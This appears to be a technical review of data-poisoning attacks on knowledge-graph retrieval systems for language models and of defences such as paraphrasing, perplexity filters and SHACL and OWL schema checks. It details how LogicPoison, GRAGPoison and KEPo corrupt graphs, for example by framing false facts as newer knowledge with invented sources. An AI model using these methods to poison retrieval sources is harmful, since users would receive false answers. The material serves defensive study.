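# Defences against structural corruption in knowledge-graph-based RAG, and how they fare against type-preserving attacks

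## How GraphRAG uses a knowledge graph, and where its structure can be corrupted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question, then gives that material to a large language model along with the question, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory alone. Most such programs search by similarity of meaning. They turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well when a single passage holds the answer, but less well when the answer depends on facts from different documents, because some of the passages needed may have little in common with the question.

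GraphRAG addresses that weakness with a knowledge graph, a set of facts about how named things relate to one another. The term "GraphRAG" covers any system that gives a language model evidence retrieved from a knowledge graph, including the product Microsoft GraphRAG.

An attacker can also corrupt the graph's structure by changing which entities it connects, or by which relation. This structural corruption can change the answers while the text still reads well. In a type-preserving attack, the attacker replaces an entity only with another of the same type, such as one person with another, so the graph still connects the right kinds of things. LogicPoison (2026) is the main published example. Researchers have proposed detecting structural corruption by applying schema rules, scoring links for anomalies, checking each step of the evidence, retrieving the evidence more than once, and comparing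 the graph with trusted sources.

### Triples, types and paths

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, write a graph as G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations, and T, the set of facts, a subset of E × R × E. In a drawing of the graph the entities are nodes and each triple is an arrow, or edge, from head to tail. Four triples give a graph small enough to check by eye:

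- (Film X, directed_by, Ana)
- (Ana, born_in, Porto)
- (Film Y, directed_by, Ben)
- (Ben, born_in, Oslo)

Each entity also has a type. Two are films, two are people and two are cities. A schema is a set of rules about types and relations. For example, a rule might require born_in to run from a person to a place.

Answering the question "Where was the director of Film X born?" takes two hops, each a step along one relation. The first goes from Film X along directed_by to Ana, and the second goes from Ana along born_in to Porto, which is the answer. The question doesn't mention Ana, so the system has to find her in the graph. Zhao and colleagues call such a chain of triples a reasoning path, and its sequence of relations, here (directed_by, born_in), a relation path. The same question about Film Y follows the same relation path but ends in Oslo.

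### One document through the pipeline

In many GraphRAG systems, a language model extracts the triples from text, and each later stage builds on its output. Suppose the collection contains a short article that reads, "Ana directed Film X. She was born in Porto." *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft GraphRAG processes a document like this.

The program first cuts documents into chunks. Longer chunks save money because the model has fewer to process, but it misses more of what came early in each one. For every chunk, the program prompts the model to list the important entities and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. The example article should yield Film X, Ana and Porto, plus two relationships. Edge and colleagues describe this step as a kind of summarising, because the model may produce relationships that are not explicit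 in the text. A correct edge may therefore have no single sentence that supports it, which makes edges harder to check against their sources later.

The program then merges mentions of the same entity from different chunks. The version that Edge and colleagues tested matches names as exact strings, so the director gets a second node if another article calls her "Ana M.", and two directors both called Ana share one node. When several chunks give the same relationship, the program keeps one edge and uses the number of repeats as its weight. It then summarises the collected descriptions of each node and edge.

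Microsoft GraphRAG then groups the graph into communities. The Leiden algorithm finds clusters of closely connected nodes, then clusters within those clusters, until none divides further. The model writes a report on each community. For the smallest communities, the program adds edges to the prompt until it is full, starting with those whose two ends are best connected. Reports on larger communities are built partly from the reports on smaller ones. By this point, the content of a false edge may have spread into an edge description, a community report and the reports on the larger communities above it.

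Retrieval depends on how broad the question is. For broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are, the model drafts partial answers from the community reports, scores each from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, and combines the best. For narrow ones, such as the birthplace question, the system uses local search. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The retriever compares the question with the entity descriptions and collects the most relevant entities, relations, community reports and chunks of original text, favouring relations attached to well-connected entities. On the clean graph, it should retrieve both of Ana's edges and the article, and the model should answer Porto.

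### Other systems that build the graph from text

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative that needs less computation. LightRAG extracts entities and relations in much the same way but does not group entities into communities. The model draws specific and general keywords from the question, and the retriever matches the specific ones to entities and the general ones to relations. The retriever then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it found. The answering model reads the names and descriptions of these entities and relations, along with excerpts from the source text.

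LightRAG stores a type with each entity, but it has no fixed list of relation labels. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports 460 distinct labels across LightRAG's 421 relations on one sample of encyclopedic prose. Labels can outnumber relations because one relation can carry several keywords. A schema rule about born_in is hard to apply to such a graph, because the same fact might appear under "birthplace", "origin" or "early life".

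HippoRAG 2, introduced in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), uses its graph to rank passages. A language model extracts triples without a schema, and the system adds a synonym edge between any two phrases whose embeddings are similar enough. Each passage is also a node, with an edge to every phrase extracted from it. At question time, the system finds the triples closest to the question, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining triples, together with all the passages, become starting points for Personalized PageRank. It scores nodes by a random walk that repeatedly jumps back to the starting points, so nodes near them score highest. The answering model receives the top-ranked passages but not the triples. If the filter leaves no triples, the system uses ordinary similarity search instead.

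*GFM-RAG* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in the same way. It links names with similar meanings, such as "USA" and "United States of America", by an edge labelled "equivalent", and records which documents mention each entity. A small neural network passes information along the edges, starting from the entities in the question, and scores every entity for relevance. The system uses those scores to rank documents, which the answering model then reads.

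The effect of structural corruption depends on what the answering model reads. If an attacker alters an edge in LightRAG's graph, the model may read a description of the false fact, perhaps beside an excerpt that contradicts it. In HippoRAG 2 or GFM-RAG, the same edit can rank the right passage lower or a wrong one higher, but it cannot change the text of any passage. These are predictions based on the systems' designs.

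### Graphs that people maintain

Other GraphRAG systems start from an existing graph, such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, or SNOMED CT, a graph of medical terms, so their pipeline begins at retrieval. Zhao and colleagues, who call these systems KG-RAG, tested four that retrieve evidence in different ways. RoG uses a fine-tuned model to propose relation paths that suit the question, then looks for matching chains of triples. For the birthplace question, it would ideally propose (directed_by, born_in). SubgraphRAG scores triples one at a time and keeps the best. The system then typically writes the retrieved triples into the prompt as text. The prompt may not include a source article, so the model may have only its own memory to check a false triple against.

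Curated graphs tend to have a fixed vocabulary of relations, which makes rules easier to write. Graphs that a model builds from text also contain many unintentional errors. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026), a framework for measuring how trustworthy such graphs are, lists invented facts, inconsistent relation names, and results that differ between runs. A defence has to distinguish hostile edits from these errors.

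### The edits an attacker can make

An attacker who inserts an edge adds a false triple without changing the true ones. If the attacker adds (Film X, directed_by, Ben) to the example, Film X has two directors, and the question leads to both Porto and Oslo. Injection attacks insert edges by adding either false triples or false text that the extractor turns into triples.

Deleting an edge breaks a path. Without (Ana, born_in, Porto), the system cannot complete the second hop, though it may still answer correctly. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues found in a small trial that a capable model can fill such a gap from memory. That is unlikely to help with private documents the model never saw in training.

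Changing a relation keeps both entities but alters how they are connected. If the edge between Ana and Porto changes from born_in to lives_in, Porto is still her neighbour but no longer answers the question.

An entity swap keeps the relation and replaces the head or the tail. The attacker can swap names in every mention in the collection (a uniform swap) or only in some mentions or edges (a selective swap).

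### The access each edit needs

Adding documents requires the least access, because the attacker only needs the system to take in a text they created, such as a web page it crawls. Liang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who can't see the existing documents or the graph and has to guess from the target questions which entities and relations the graph contains. How soon the text takes effect depends on the system. According to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), LightRAG and the original HippoRAG add new documents as they arrive, while systems that cluster entities into communities have to rebuild in full.

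An added document cannot directly remove anything from the graph. LightRAG takes the union of the existing graph and the new document's graph, so every old edge remains. The attacker can still make a true fact less prominent, because repetition raises the weight of a false edge in Microsoft GraphRAG, and a false description goes into the same merged summary as the true ones.

To edit existing documents, an attacker needs write access to their source, such as a wiki, a shared drive, or the feed that supplies the collection. The attacker can then remove true statements as well as add false ones, and the changes reach the graph when the system re-indexes the documents. To delete a fact from the graph, the attacker has to find and edit every document that supports it, because the extractor can restore the edge from a single unedited one.

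An attacker who writes directly to the graph store does not need to tamper with the text. This requires an account on the database or on the server in front of it, and the account's permissions determine which edits are possible. In the knowledge-graph service of ArcGIS, a mapping platform, one operation adds, updates and deletes entities and relationships. It works only for users with editing privileges, and only where the service allows editing. Zhao and colleagues restrict their attacker to inserting triples, on the grounds that many public graphs, including Wikidata, require extra permissions to edit or delete. Their attacker can inspect the whole graph but cannot see the retriever, the model or the correct answers, and builds each false triple from entities and relations already in the graph.

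Private stores may be less well guarded. The installation notes in HKUDS's *LightRAG* code repository advise operators to set up authentication before putting the server on a network, because every endpoint is public without it. NeelM0906 (2025), a contributor, proposed endpoints for creating entities and relations and for merging duplicate entities. The merge endpoint, meant for fixing misspelt names, moves all of one entity's relations to another. On a server with this endpoint, a single call merging Ana into Ben would make Ben the director of both films and give him two birthplaces.

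LightRAG also keeps its graph, embeddings and text chunks in separate stores, and operators can put the graph in a separate database such as Neo4j. An attacker with only that database's password could change the edges but not the other two stores, and the mismatch could reveal the edit. However, HKUDS supplies a repair tool that rebuilds the embeddings from the graph and text chunks. Running it after the attack would copy the false edge into the embedding index and could remove the mismatch.

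The table sets the edits against the three ways in. Its entries are deductions from how the pipelines work.

| Edit | Adding documents | Editing documents | Writing to the graph store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an edge | Yes, if the extractor picks up the false statement | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with permission to create |
| Delete an edge | No | Yes, if no remaining document supports the fact | Yes, with permission to delete |
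| Change a relation | No; the false relation sits beside the true one | Yes, if no remaining document supports the old relation | Yes, with permission to update |
| Exchange entities | No; the false edge sits beside the true one | Yes, across all mentions or only some | Yes, with permission to update |

### How researchers score attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the attack succeeds, but studies define success differently. For untargeted attacks, Liang and colleagues count any answer other than the correct one as a success. For targeted attacks, the system has to give the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. Suppose the attacker wants "Oslo" for the birthplace question and the system wrongly answers "Lisbon". This counts as a success only under the untargeted rule. That rule also counts questions that the system would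 have got wrong without any attack. Zhao and colleagues fix a set of wrong answers for each question in advance to separate the attack's effect from the system's ordinary errors.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Even a small rate produces many false alarms on a large graph. At 1%, a detector that scans 100,000 true edges flags 1,000 of them, and the attacker may have added only a handful.

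AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It doesn't depend on the threshold the operator picks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the scores separate poisoned items from clean ones perfectly.

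## Attacks that rewire the graph while the text still reads well

Most published attacks on GraphRAG are injection attacks, which add false text to the collection. In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that only swaps names in documents the system already holds, so the extractor connects the wrong entities. They argue that added text tends to form small, isolated clusters in the graph, which retrieval seldom reaches. A swapped name takes the place of an entity that the rest of the graph already depends on.

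### How LogicPoison chooses and exchanges names

An attacker who can't see the graph has to guess which entities matter most in it. In LogicPoison, the attacker bases this guess on how many documents mention each name, since a name that many documents mention will usually become a node with many edges. To get the counts, the attacker runs every document through a named-entity recogniser, a small program that finds names in text and labels their types. Xiao and colleagues take the most frequent 5% of names in each type. The recogniser found 71,508 entities in the documents of HotpotQA, one of their three benchmarks, so 5% is about 3,600 names.

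A list of frequent names may omit an obscure film that matters to a particular question, so the attacker makes a second list. The attacker uses a language model to identify the entities that the answer to each target question depends on, then keeps those that occur in the documents.

The attacker merges the two lists, sorts the names by type and arranges each type in a ring. The attacker then replaces each name with the next one in its ring, in every document that mentions it. This swap is uniform, meaning that each name replaces exactly one other. The questions and reference answers keep the original names.

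The altered sentences are usually as grammatical as the originals. For example, "Ana directed Film X" becomes "Ben directed Film X". But entities of the "same type" can be only loosely alike, because the recogniser has just 18 types. One covers both cities and countries, so a swap can replace a city with a country. Others cover dates and plain numbers. Pronouns also don't change, so the second sentence of the example article, "She was born in Porto", would now follow Ben's name.

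### What Xiao and colleagues measured

Xiao and colleagues drew 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and scored every answer by two rules. An attack succeeds under the string rule if the response does not contain the text of the true answer, and under the judge rule if a language model decides that the response does not match the true answer. The table gives both success rates, string rule first, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

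| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 78.4% / 92.2% | 78.4% / 95.6% | 91.4% / 97.0% |
| GFM-RAG | 81.0% / 78.0% | 71.6% / 76.0% | 92.6% / 93.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 73.6% / 66.2% | 82.8% / 71.8% | 90.2% / 88.0% |
| Ordinary RAG, no graph | 92.0% / 91.6% | 90.0% / 91.6% | 99.2% / 99.2% |

With two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, string-rule rates on the three graph systems ranged from 71.4% to 95.0%. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG, an older attack that adds passages stating a false answer. It reached 57.2% to 74.8% on the same systems with GPT-4o-mini. LogicPoison's lead varies, and on HotpotQA the judge scored the two attacks almost the same against HippoRAG 2, at 66.2% and 66.0%.

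The bottom row of the table counts against the claim that LogicPoison exploits the graph in particular. By the string rule, ordinary RAG did worse than all three graph systems on every benchmark. Ordinary RAG has no graph to rewire, so much of the damage probably comes from the false statements that the answering model reads.

Xiao and colleagues also tested each list of names separately on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Swapping only the frequent names came within five points of the full attack, as scored by the string rule, on both Microsoft GraphRAG and GFM-RAG and with all three models. An attacker can therefore do most of this damage without knowing what users will ask.

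### The floor under the success rates

Both scoring rules are untargeted, so they also count the system's ordinary errors. Xiao and colleagues do not report accuracy without an attack, but two of their weaker comparison attacks give a rough idea of the ordinary error rate. The naive attack adds the question itself to the collection as a document. GCG adds character strings optimised to mislead a model, and the extractor finds little in them to turn into triples. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, both attacks scored between 18.0% and 20.8% by the string rule, for both graph systems and all three models. This close agreement suggests that the ordinary error rate is around 19%.

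If so, the attack's own effect is smaller than the headline figure. On Microsoft GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini, the naive attack scored 18.8% and LogicPoison 78.4%. Assuming that questions the system already missed stay missed, LogicPoison spoiled (78.4 − 18.8) / (100 − 18.8), or about 73%, of the answers that would have been right. The same calculation gives 65% for GFM-RAG. Those are still severe losses. The MuSiQue results can't be corrected this way, because the naive attack ran only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The baseline error rate on MuSiQue may well be higher, since its questions need longer reasoning, and that could account for part of the 90%-plus scores in the last column.

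The string rule can also miss successful attacks. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the judge rejected 95.6% of Microsoft GraphRAG's answers, but only 78.4% lacked the true string, so at least 17% contained it and were still judged wrong. This could happen when a long response mentions the true name in passing.

### What the logic-chain hit rate counts

Xiao and colleagues measured what they call the logic-chain hit rate, which is how often the retriever finds every entity in the chain that a question needs. Across the three benchmarks, the rate fell under attack from 80.30% to 4.89% for GFM-RAG and from 87.13% to 2.59% for HippoRAG 2. They take this as proof that the attack severs the connections that reasoning depends on.

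The measure matches entities by name, and the attack changes those names. Suppose the attacker swaps Ana and Ben everywhere. A retriever that follows the right path from Film X now finds Ben and then Porto, but the reference chain lists Ana, so the question counts as a miss. The attacker picks names partly because the questions depend on them, so a collapse in this measure partly results from how the attack chooses its targets.

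The answers also suggest that the hit rate counts some renamed chains as missing. With GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted about a quarter of HippoRAG 2's answers under attack, averaged over the three benchmarks, which is roughly ten times the share of chains counted as found. The comparison is loose, because the hit rate covers only chains of more than two entities and the model may have answered some questions from memory. A fairer test would restore the original names in the retrieved evidence before comparing them, to distinguish broken paths from renamed ones. This would be easy, since the exchange of names is reversible.

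### The access LogicPoison needs

Xiao and colleagues describe the graph as a black box, but the attacker they simulate must be able to read the whole document collection to count name frequencies and edit all of it to replace every mention. Someone who can only plant a web page could not do this. With full access, choosing and replacing the frequent names took only 125 seconds on average and required no calls to a language model.

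The attack adds no tokens, which Xiao and colleagues present as a sign of stealth, but they do not report how many existing words it changes. The number must be large, because the targets are the names that appear in the most documents. They also did not test an attacker who could edit only one document in ten, which would leave old and new names side by side across the collection.

### Which exchanges can change an answer

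The four-triple example shows that some uniform swaps do no harm to a given question. Exchange Ana and Ben everywhere, and the graph becomes:

- (Film X, directed_by, Ben)
- (Ben, born_in, Porto)
- (Film Y, directed_by, Ana)
- (Ana, born_in, Oslo)

The director of Film X was still born in Porto, because the director's name has changed on both edges of the path. To change the answer, the attacker has to swap a name at one end. Swapping either Film X with Film Y or Porto with Oslo changes the answer to Oslo.

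The one worked case that Xiao and colleagues provide illustrates a different attack from the one their method section defines. The question is where the director of the film *Gaby: A True Story* was born. On the clean graph, the path runs through Luis Mandoki to Mexico City. After the attack, they write, Quentin Tarantino replaces Mandoki and the system answers Knoxville, where Tarantino was born. But if the attacker replaces every mention, the sentence that gave Mandoki's birthplace now gives Mexico City as Tarantino's, and the path should still end there. The system would answer Knoxville only if the attacker left the old names in the sentences about birthplaces, or if the model learned Tarantino's birthplace in training.

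Xiao and colleagues say that the list of names drawn from the questions captures the bridging entities, such as Ana, that connect one hop to the next, but they instruct the model to use only the question's wording and add no outside knowledge. For "Where was the director of Film X born?", the model can return "Film X" or a description like "the director of Film X", but not "Ana". The attacker discards the description because it matches no name in the documents. The remaining names are mostly those that appear in the question, which are the ones that do the damage when exchanged.

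Real text may also make the swap less uniform than the formula. If the attacker's list contains "Luis Mandoki" but not "Mandoki", the shorter form will still refer to the original person. The printed algorithm also replaces names one after another in the same running text. Followed literally, it would turn every Ana into Ben and then every Ben, including the new ones, into Ana, so both directors would end up as Ana, with two birthplaces. The formula rules this out, and the released code may well make all the replacements at once. The difference matters greatly to a defender because a partial or collapsed swap leaves contradictions to find, while a true one-to-one exchange leaves the documents consistent with one another.

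### Attacks that add a competing fact

Injection attacks deliberately create contradictions in the graph, and much of the attacker's effort goes into getting the model to choose the false claim. GRAGPoison, introduced by Liang and colleagues, does this by adding false relations. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware both depend on the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL injection. The attacker adds text saying that it uses process hollowing, another technique, so the graph now links Stuxnet to both. The false tail entity has the same type as the true one, so a rule about which types a relation may connect would accept both relations.

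Liang and colleagues found that simply contradicting a true fact has little effect, because the model often detects the conflict and keeps the true fact. The attacker therefore presents the false fact as a change, for example by stating that Stuxnet has used a different technique since a certain date. Leaving out the date lowered the attack's success rate by 18.3 points on average, more than leaving out any other part of the wording. The attacker also adds invented facts around the false technique, because the retriever is more likely to select entities that look well connected. Adding three of these facts raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points compared with adding none.

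With GPT-4o writing the false text, GRAGPoison succeeded against Microsoft GraphRAG on 89.2% of questions from MuSiQue, 76.1% on geography, 75.8% on medicine and 96.4% on cyber-security, where any wrong answer counts as a success. PoisonedRAG scored between 57.6% and 68.4% on the same sets. Accuracy on questions outside the target set did not fall. LogicPoison is not designed to confine its effects to target questions, so an operator who monitors overall accuracy would be more likely to notice it.

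*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its attack around a story in which newer knowledge replaces the correct answer. The attacker first asks the system the target question to learn that answer. The attacker then writes a text that starts from the correct answer, describes it as the older view, and cites an invented recent source for the false replacement. In the paper's example, the text begins with a correct account of how doctors diagnose rectal cancer, then replaces it with PET scans and genetic profiling, citing a "2024 International Oncology Report". Because the text mentions true facts before the false one, its triples attach to parts of the graph that retrieval for the question will reach.

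Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response supports the attacker's chosen answer and does not contradict it elsewhere, which is a stricter rule than Xiao or Liang use. By that rule, KEPo succeeded on an average of 72.2% of questions across three datasets against local search in a simplified version of Microsoft GraphRAG. The average was lower, at 31.7%, against global search, which uses summaries of whole communities. It was 61.7% against HippoRAG 2, 65.3% against LightRAG's local search and 50.3% against LightRAG's global search.

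They also report the success rate on only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. For local search on the simplified GraphRAG, this restriction lowers the rate from 72.2% to 63.1%. LogicPoison does not report this figure, and the nine-point gap shows how much the restriction can matter even under a strict rule.

GRAGPoison did much worse in their tests than in the original ones, scoring 28.7% on medical questions under local search. They rebuilt the attack from its description, gave it one false text per question, and used different medical questions, so the two sets of results do not measure the same thing. On MuSiQue, the only dataset used in both sets of tests, it scored 80.2% in theirs.

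Zhao and colleagues simulate an attacker who inserts triples directly into a maintained graph, so a filter that looks for oddly worded documents has no text to check.

### Attacks that edit a few words

An attacker can also make a few small edits to trusted documents instead of adding text or exchanging names throughout a collection. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*.

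In the targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the system give a particular wrong answer. They find the graph community in which the entity behind the question is most central, identify the text chunks that contribute to it, and have a language model rewrite the three or so that matter most. The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2% about the Japanese asset price bubble. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes the success rate by three to five percentage points. The attack changed an average of 155 to 334 words per document, and the smallest rewrite changed 48 words out of 94,496.

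Wen and colleagues state that their attacker has no access to the constructed graph, but the selection step requires a measure of how central each entity is in each community. An attacker would have to build a copy of the graph from the same documents, which means reading all of them. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison for that reason.

The universal attack targets no particular question. GraphRAG has to link "Ana", "the director" and "she" to one person before it can attach all of Ana's facts to one node. The attacker rewords a few such references so that this linking fails, which splits the facts across several nodes and breaks paths between them. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words (0.045%) reduced accuracy on Microsoft GraphRAG from 95% to 50%. On LightRAG, accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. The attack doesn't swap entities, so it isn't type-preserving in the way LogicPoison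 is, but it shows how little text an attacker may need to change.

Some of the reported damage to the graph may come from variation between extractions rather than the attack. Before the attack, Microsoft GraphRAG extracted 379 edges from the same 134,072-word article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. After the attack changed 60 words, only 27.7% of those edges reappeared, a loss of about 274. Language models rarely extract quite the same graph twice, even from identical text, and Wen and colleagues do not report a second extraction from the clean article, so it's impossible to tell how many of the lost edges the attack removed. The fall in accuracy has a better control, since replacing words with synonyms at random points in the structure lowered Microsoft GraphRAG's accuracy only from 95% to 85%.

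### Rewording the question

Four of these teams tested defences that examine the question or the text, and two of those defences recur. In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the question before retrieval, so that text written to match the original wording may no longer match. Perplexity filtering flags passages in the documents to which a language model assigns low probability. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) also tests both, in its appendix, on injected text in the style of GRAGPoison, and proposes its own defence, HoG-GRAG.

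| Study | Attack | Paraphrasing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | LogicPoison | Success fell by 0 to 1.0 points | AUC 0.57 |
| Liang and colleagues | GRAGPoison | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points | AUC 0.53 and 0.68 |
| Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues | Injected text | Success of 90.33% to 100% remained | AUC 0.54 and 0.64 |
| Chen and colleagues | KEPo | Success fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points | Not tested |
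| Wen and colleagues | Small edits | Not tested | Found 4% to 6% of altered chunks |

Paraphrasing fails for much the same reason each time. "Where was the director of Film X born?" and "What is the birthplace of Film X's director?" both lead to the Film X node, where the false edge is attached. Xiao and colleagues generated five rewordings of every question, and the largest effect, measured by the judge rule, was a fall from 95.6% to 94.6%. Wen and colleagues make the same argument about their own attacks but do not test it.

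The figures from Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues look slightly more encouraging, since paraphrasing corrected the answers to as many as 9.67% of the questions in one setting. At least some of this is due to how they selected the questions. They kept only those that the system had answered correctly on clean documents and wrongly after the attack, so the attack's success rate before the defence was 100% by construction. Rewording a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. These changes partly cancel out in the other studies, but in this one every answer was already wrong, so rewording could only increase the number of right answers.

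### Scoring how natural the text looks

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives each token xᵢ a probability p(xᵢ) in view of the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)).

A perplexity filter scores garbled text higher than fluent, predictable prose, so it is suited to detecting attacks that insert strange strings. Swapping one name for another leaves the surrounding words in place, so only a few tokens become less probable, and perhaps not even those if the entities did not appear in the model's training data.

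Xiao and colleagues compared 500 clean texts with 500 altered ones and obtained an AUC of 0.57, a little better than chance. They name the scorer as OpenAI's "tiktoken cl100k_base model", but this is a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens without assigning them probabilities. They must also have used a language model, which they don't name. The choice of model matters because one that has learned who directed a film should give a wrong name a lower probability than one that hasn't. Liang and colleagues describe the procedure in nearly the same words, and both teams credit it to the PoisonedRAG paper.

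The studies that do name a language model found little more. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues scored their passages with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and got 0.54 on MuSiQue and 0.64 on HotpotQA. Wen and colleagues used GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, which detected 6% of the chunks altered by the targeted attack and 4% of those altered by the universal one. Most of the chunks it flagged were clean. Both studies tested injected or reworded text, so they are only indirect evidence about swapped names. No study in this group has scored LogicPoison's output with an identified model.

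The best AUC in the table, Liang and colleagues' 0.68, was for false text written by the small Llama 3.1 8B model. Even then, catching 80% of the false text meant flagging 60% of the clean text. The AUC for text written by GPT-4o was 0.53. Chen and colleagues designed KEPo to lower the perplexity of its false claims given the facts already in the graph. They derive an inequality to that effect, but they never tested KEPo against a perplexity filter.

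A uniform swap poses another problem for any filter of this kind, because an AUC is calculated on a mixture of clean and poisoned texts. LogicPoison targets the names that most documents mention, so an attacked collection may have few clean documents left to serve as the normal case.

Other checks on the text did no better. Wen and colleagues gave a language model a few examples and asked it to label each chunk clean or poisoned. It caught 12% of the chunks from the targeted attack and 10% from the universal one. Against the universal attack, they also measured how close in meaning each chunk was to its original. This caught 6%, a low rate that is expected because the attack picks rewordings that stay close in meaning. A defender who still has the originals can do much better with an ordinary text comparison, which would show every changed word. Chen and colleagues tried two defences against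 hidden instructions, one that tells the model to ignore commands in retrieved text and one that removes passages containing them. KEPo's text contains no commands, and its success fell by at most 0.6 points.

Xiao and colleagues measured only two defences against LogicPoison, paraphrasing and perplexity, and neither inspects the graph itself. They also discuss letting the model draw on its own knowledge but give no figures for it.

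## Schema and logic checks, and why a uniform swap passes them

A schema check examines the triples, which paraphrasing and perplexity filtering do not. The operator writes rules that a correct graph should obey, such as "a person has at most one birthplace", and a program lists the triples that break them. The program gives the reason for each alarm, so a person can follow it up. These rules can catch careless edits, but a uniform swap passes all of them unless something ties the names in the graph to the outside world.

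### Rules and the edits that break them

The table gives an example of each main kind of rule. Some of the violations use relations that the four-triple example lacks.

| Check | Example rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and range | directed_by runs from a film to a person | (Porto, directed_by, Ana) |
| Cardinality | A person has at most one birthplace | (Ana, born_in, Porto) and (Ana, born_in, Oslo) |
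| Disjoint classes | Nothing is both a person and a city | A node called "Florence" with both types |
| Inverse relations | directed_by and director_of mirror each other | (Film X, directed_by, Ben) beside (Ana, director_of, Film X) |
| Symmetric relation | married_to holds in both directions | (Ana, married_to, Carla) without (Carla, married_to, Ana) |
| Mined rule | People usually have the nationality of the country they were born in | Ana, born in Oslo, has Portuguese nationality |

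Domain and range rules specify which types of entity can appear at each end of a relation, so they catch an edit that puts a city where a film belongs. A type-preserving attack avoids such edits by design, as long as the attacker's types are at least as fine as the schema's.

Cardinality rules work best against injection attacks, which leave the true fact in place. If an attacker adds (Ana, born_in, Oslo), Ana has two birthplaces and the rule fires, although it doesn't show which one is false. But many relations have no natural limit. A film can have two directors, and malware can use several techniques, so a cardinality rule wouldn't catch GRAGPoison's example, which gives the Stuxnet malware a second technique. An attacker who knows the rules can pick a relation of this kind.

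Uncorrupted data can also break cardinality rules. For example, one source may give only a year of birth and another the full date. *FactNet* (2026), which describes a very large multilingual knowledge graph, warns that such differences in precision are common for times and quantities, and recommends converting values to the same precision before calling them contradictory.

Disjointness rules catch merges that give a node two types that should never occur together, such as a merge of a singer called Florence with the Italian city. The merge of Ana into Ben described earlier would pass these rules, because both are people, but it would break the limit of one birthplace.

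Inverse and symmetric rules compare two records of the same fact, so they catch an attacker who changes one record and overlooks the other. The check helps only if the two records come from separate sources. Some programs generate director_of edges from directed_by edges, so a forged directed_by edge always produces a matching director_of edge.

### Checking a graph with SHACL

The usual language for writing such rules is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web, made it a Recommendation in July 2017. A successor, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), was still a working draft in August 2026. SHACL works on graphs in RDF, W3C's standard format for triples, so operators have to convert graphs stored in other formats.

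A SHACL validator takes the graph to check and a set of "shapes". Each shape selects some nodes, for instance every node of type Person, and lists constraints on them. For the birthplace rule, a shape would select people, follow born_in, allow at most one value, and require that value to be a city.

W3C illustrates validation with data about three people. Its shape allows each person at most one social security number, in a fixed format. Employers must have the type Company, and a person may have no other properties. The validator reports four violations. Alice's number ends in a letter, Bob has two numbers, Calvin's employer has no type, and Calvin has a date of birth, which the shape doesn't list.

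A SHACL validator accepts a node as a Company only if the graph itself contains a triple giving it that type or a narrower one. Calvin's employer may be a real company that lacks this triple. An attacker who can write to the graph store can therefore insert (Porto, directed_by, Ana), add a triple that makes Porto a film, and pass the domain rule. The change could still violate a disjointness rule if Porto keeps its old type.

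### Reasoning with OWL

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is W3C's language for defining classes and relations with logical axioms. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms and the triples together, and reports an inconsistency if they can't all be true.

OWL rules look like SHACL constraints but behave differently. Suppose the rule is that only films have directors, and the graph contains (Porto, directed_by, Ana). A SHACL validator reports a violation, while an OWL reasoner concludes that Porto is a film. The reasoner finds a contradiction only if the ontology also declares that nothing is both a city and a film. Similarly, if Ana has two birthplaces, Porto and Oslo, and the limit is one, the reasoner concludes that they are the same place unless the ontology declares them different. An operator who wants OWL to catch false edges therefore has to declare many facts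 that seem obvious.

A reasoner can find conflicts that involve several triples. Suppose an attacker adds (Film X, directed_by, Acme) to a graph that already contains (Acme, headquartered_in, Oslo) but records no type for Acme. The reasoner infers from the first triple that Acme is a person and from the second that it is an organisation. If the ontology declares those classes disjoint, the graph is inconsistent. A simple check of recorded types would find only that Acme's type is missing.

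### Why a deleted edge is not a contradiction

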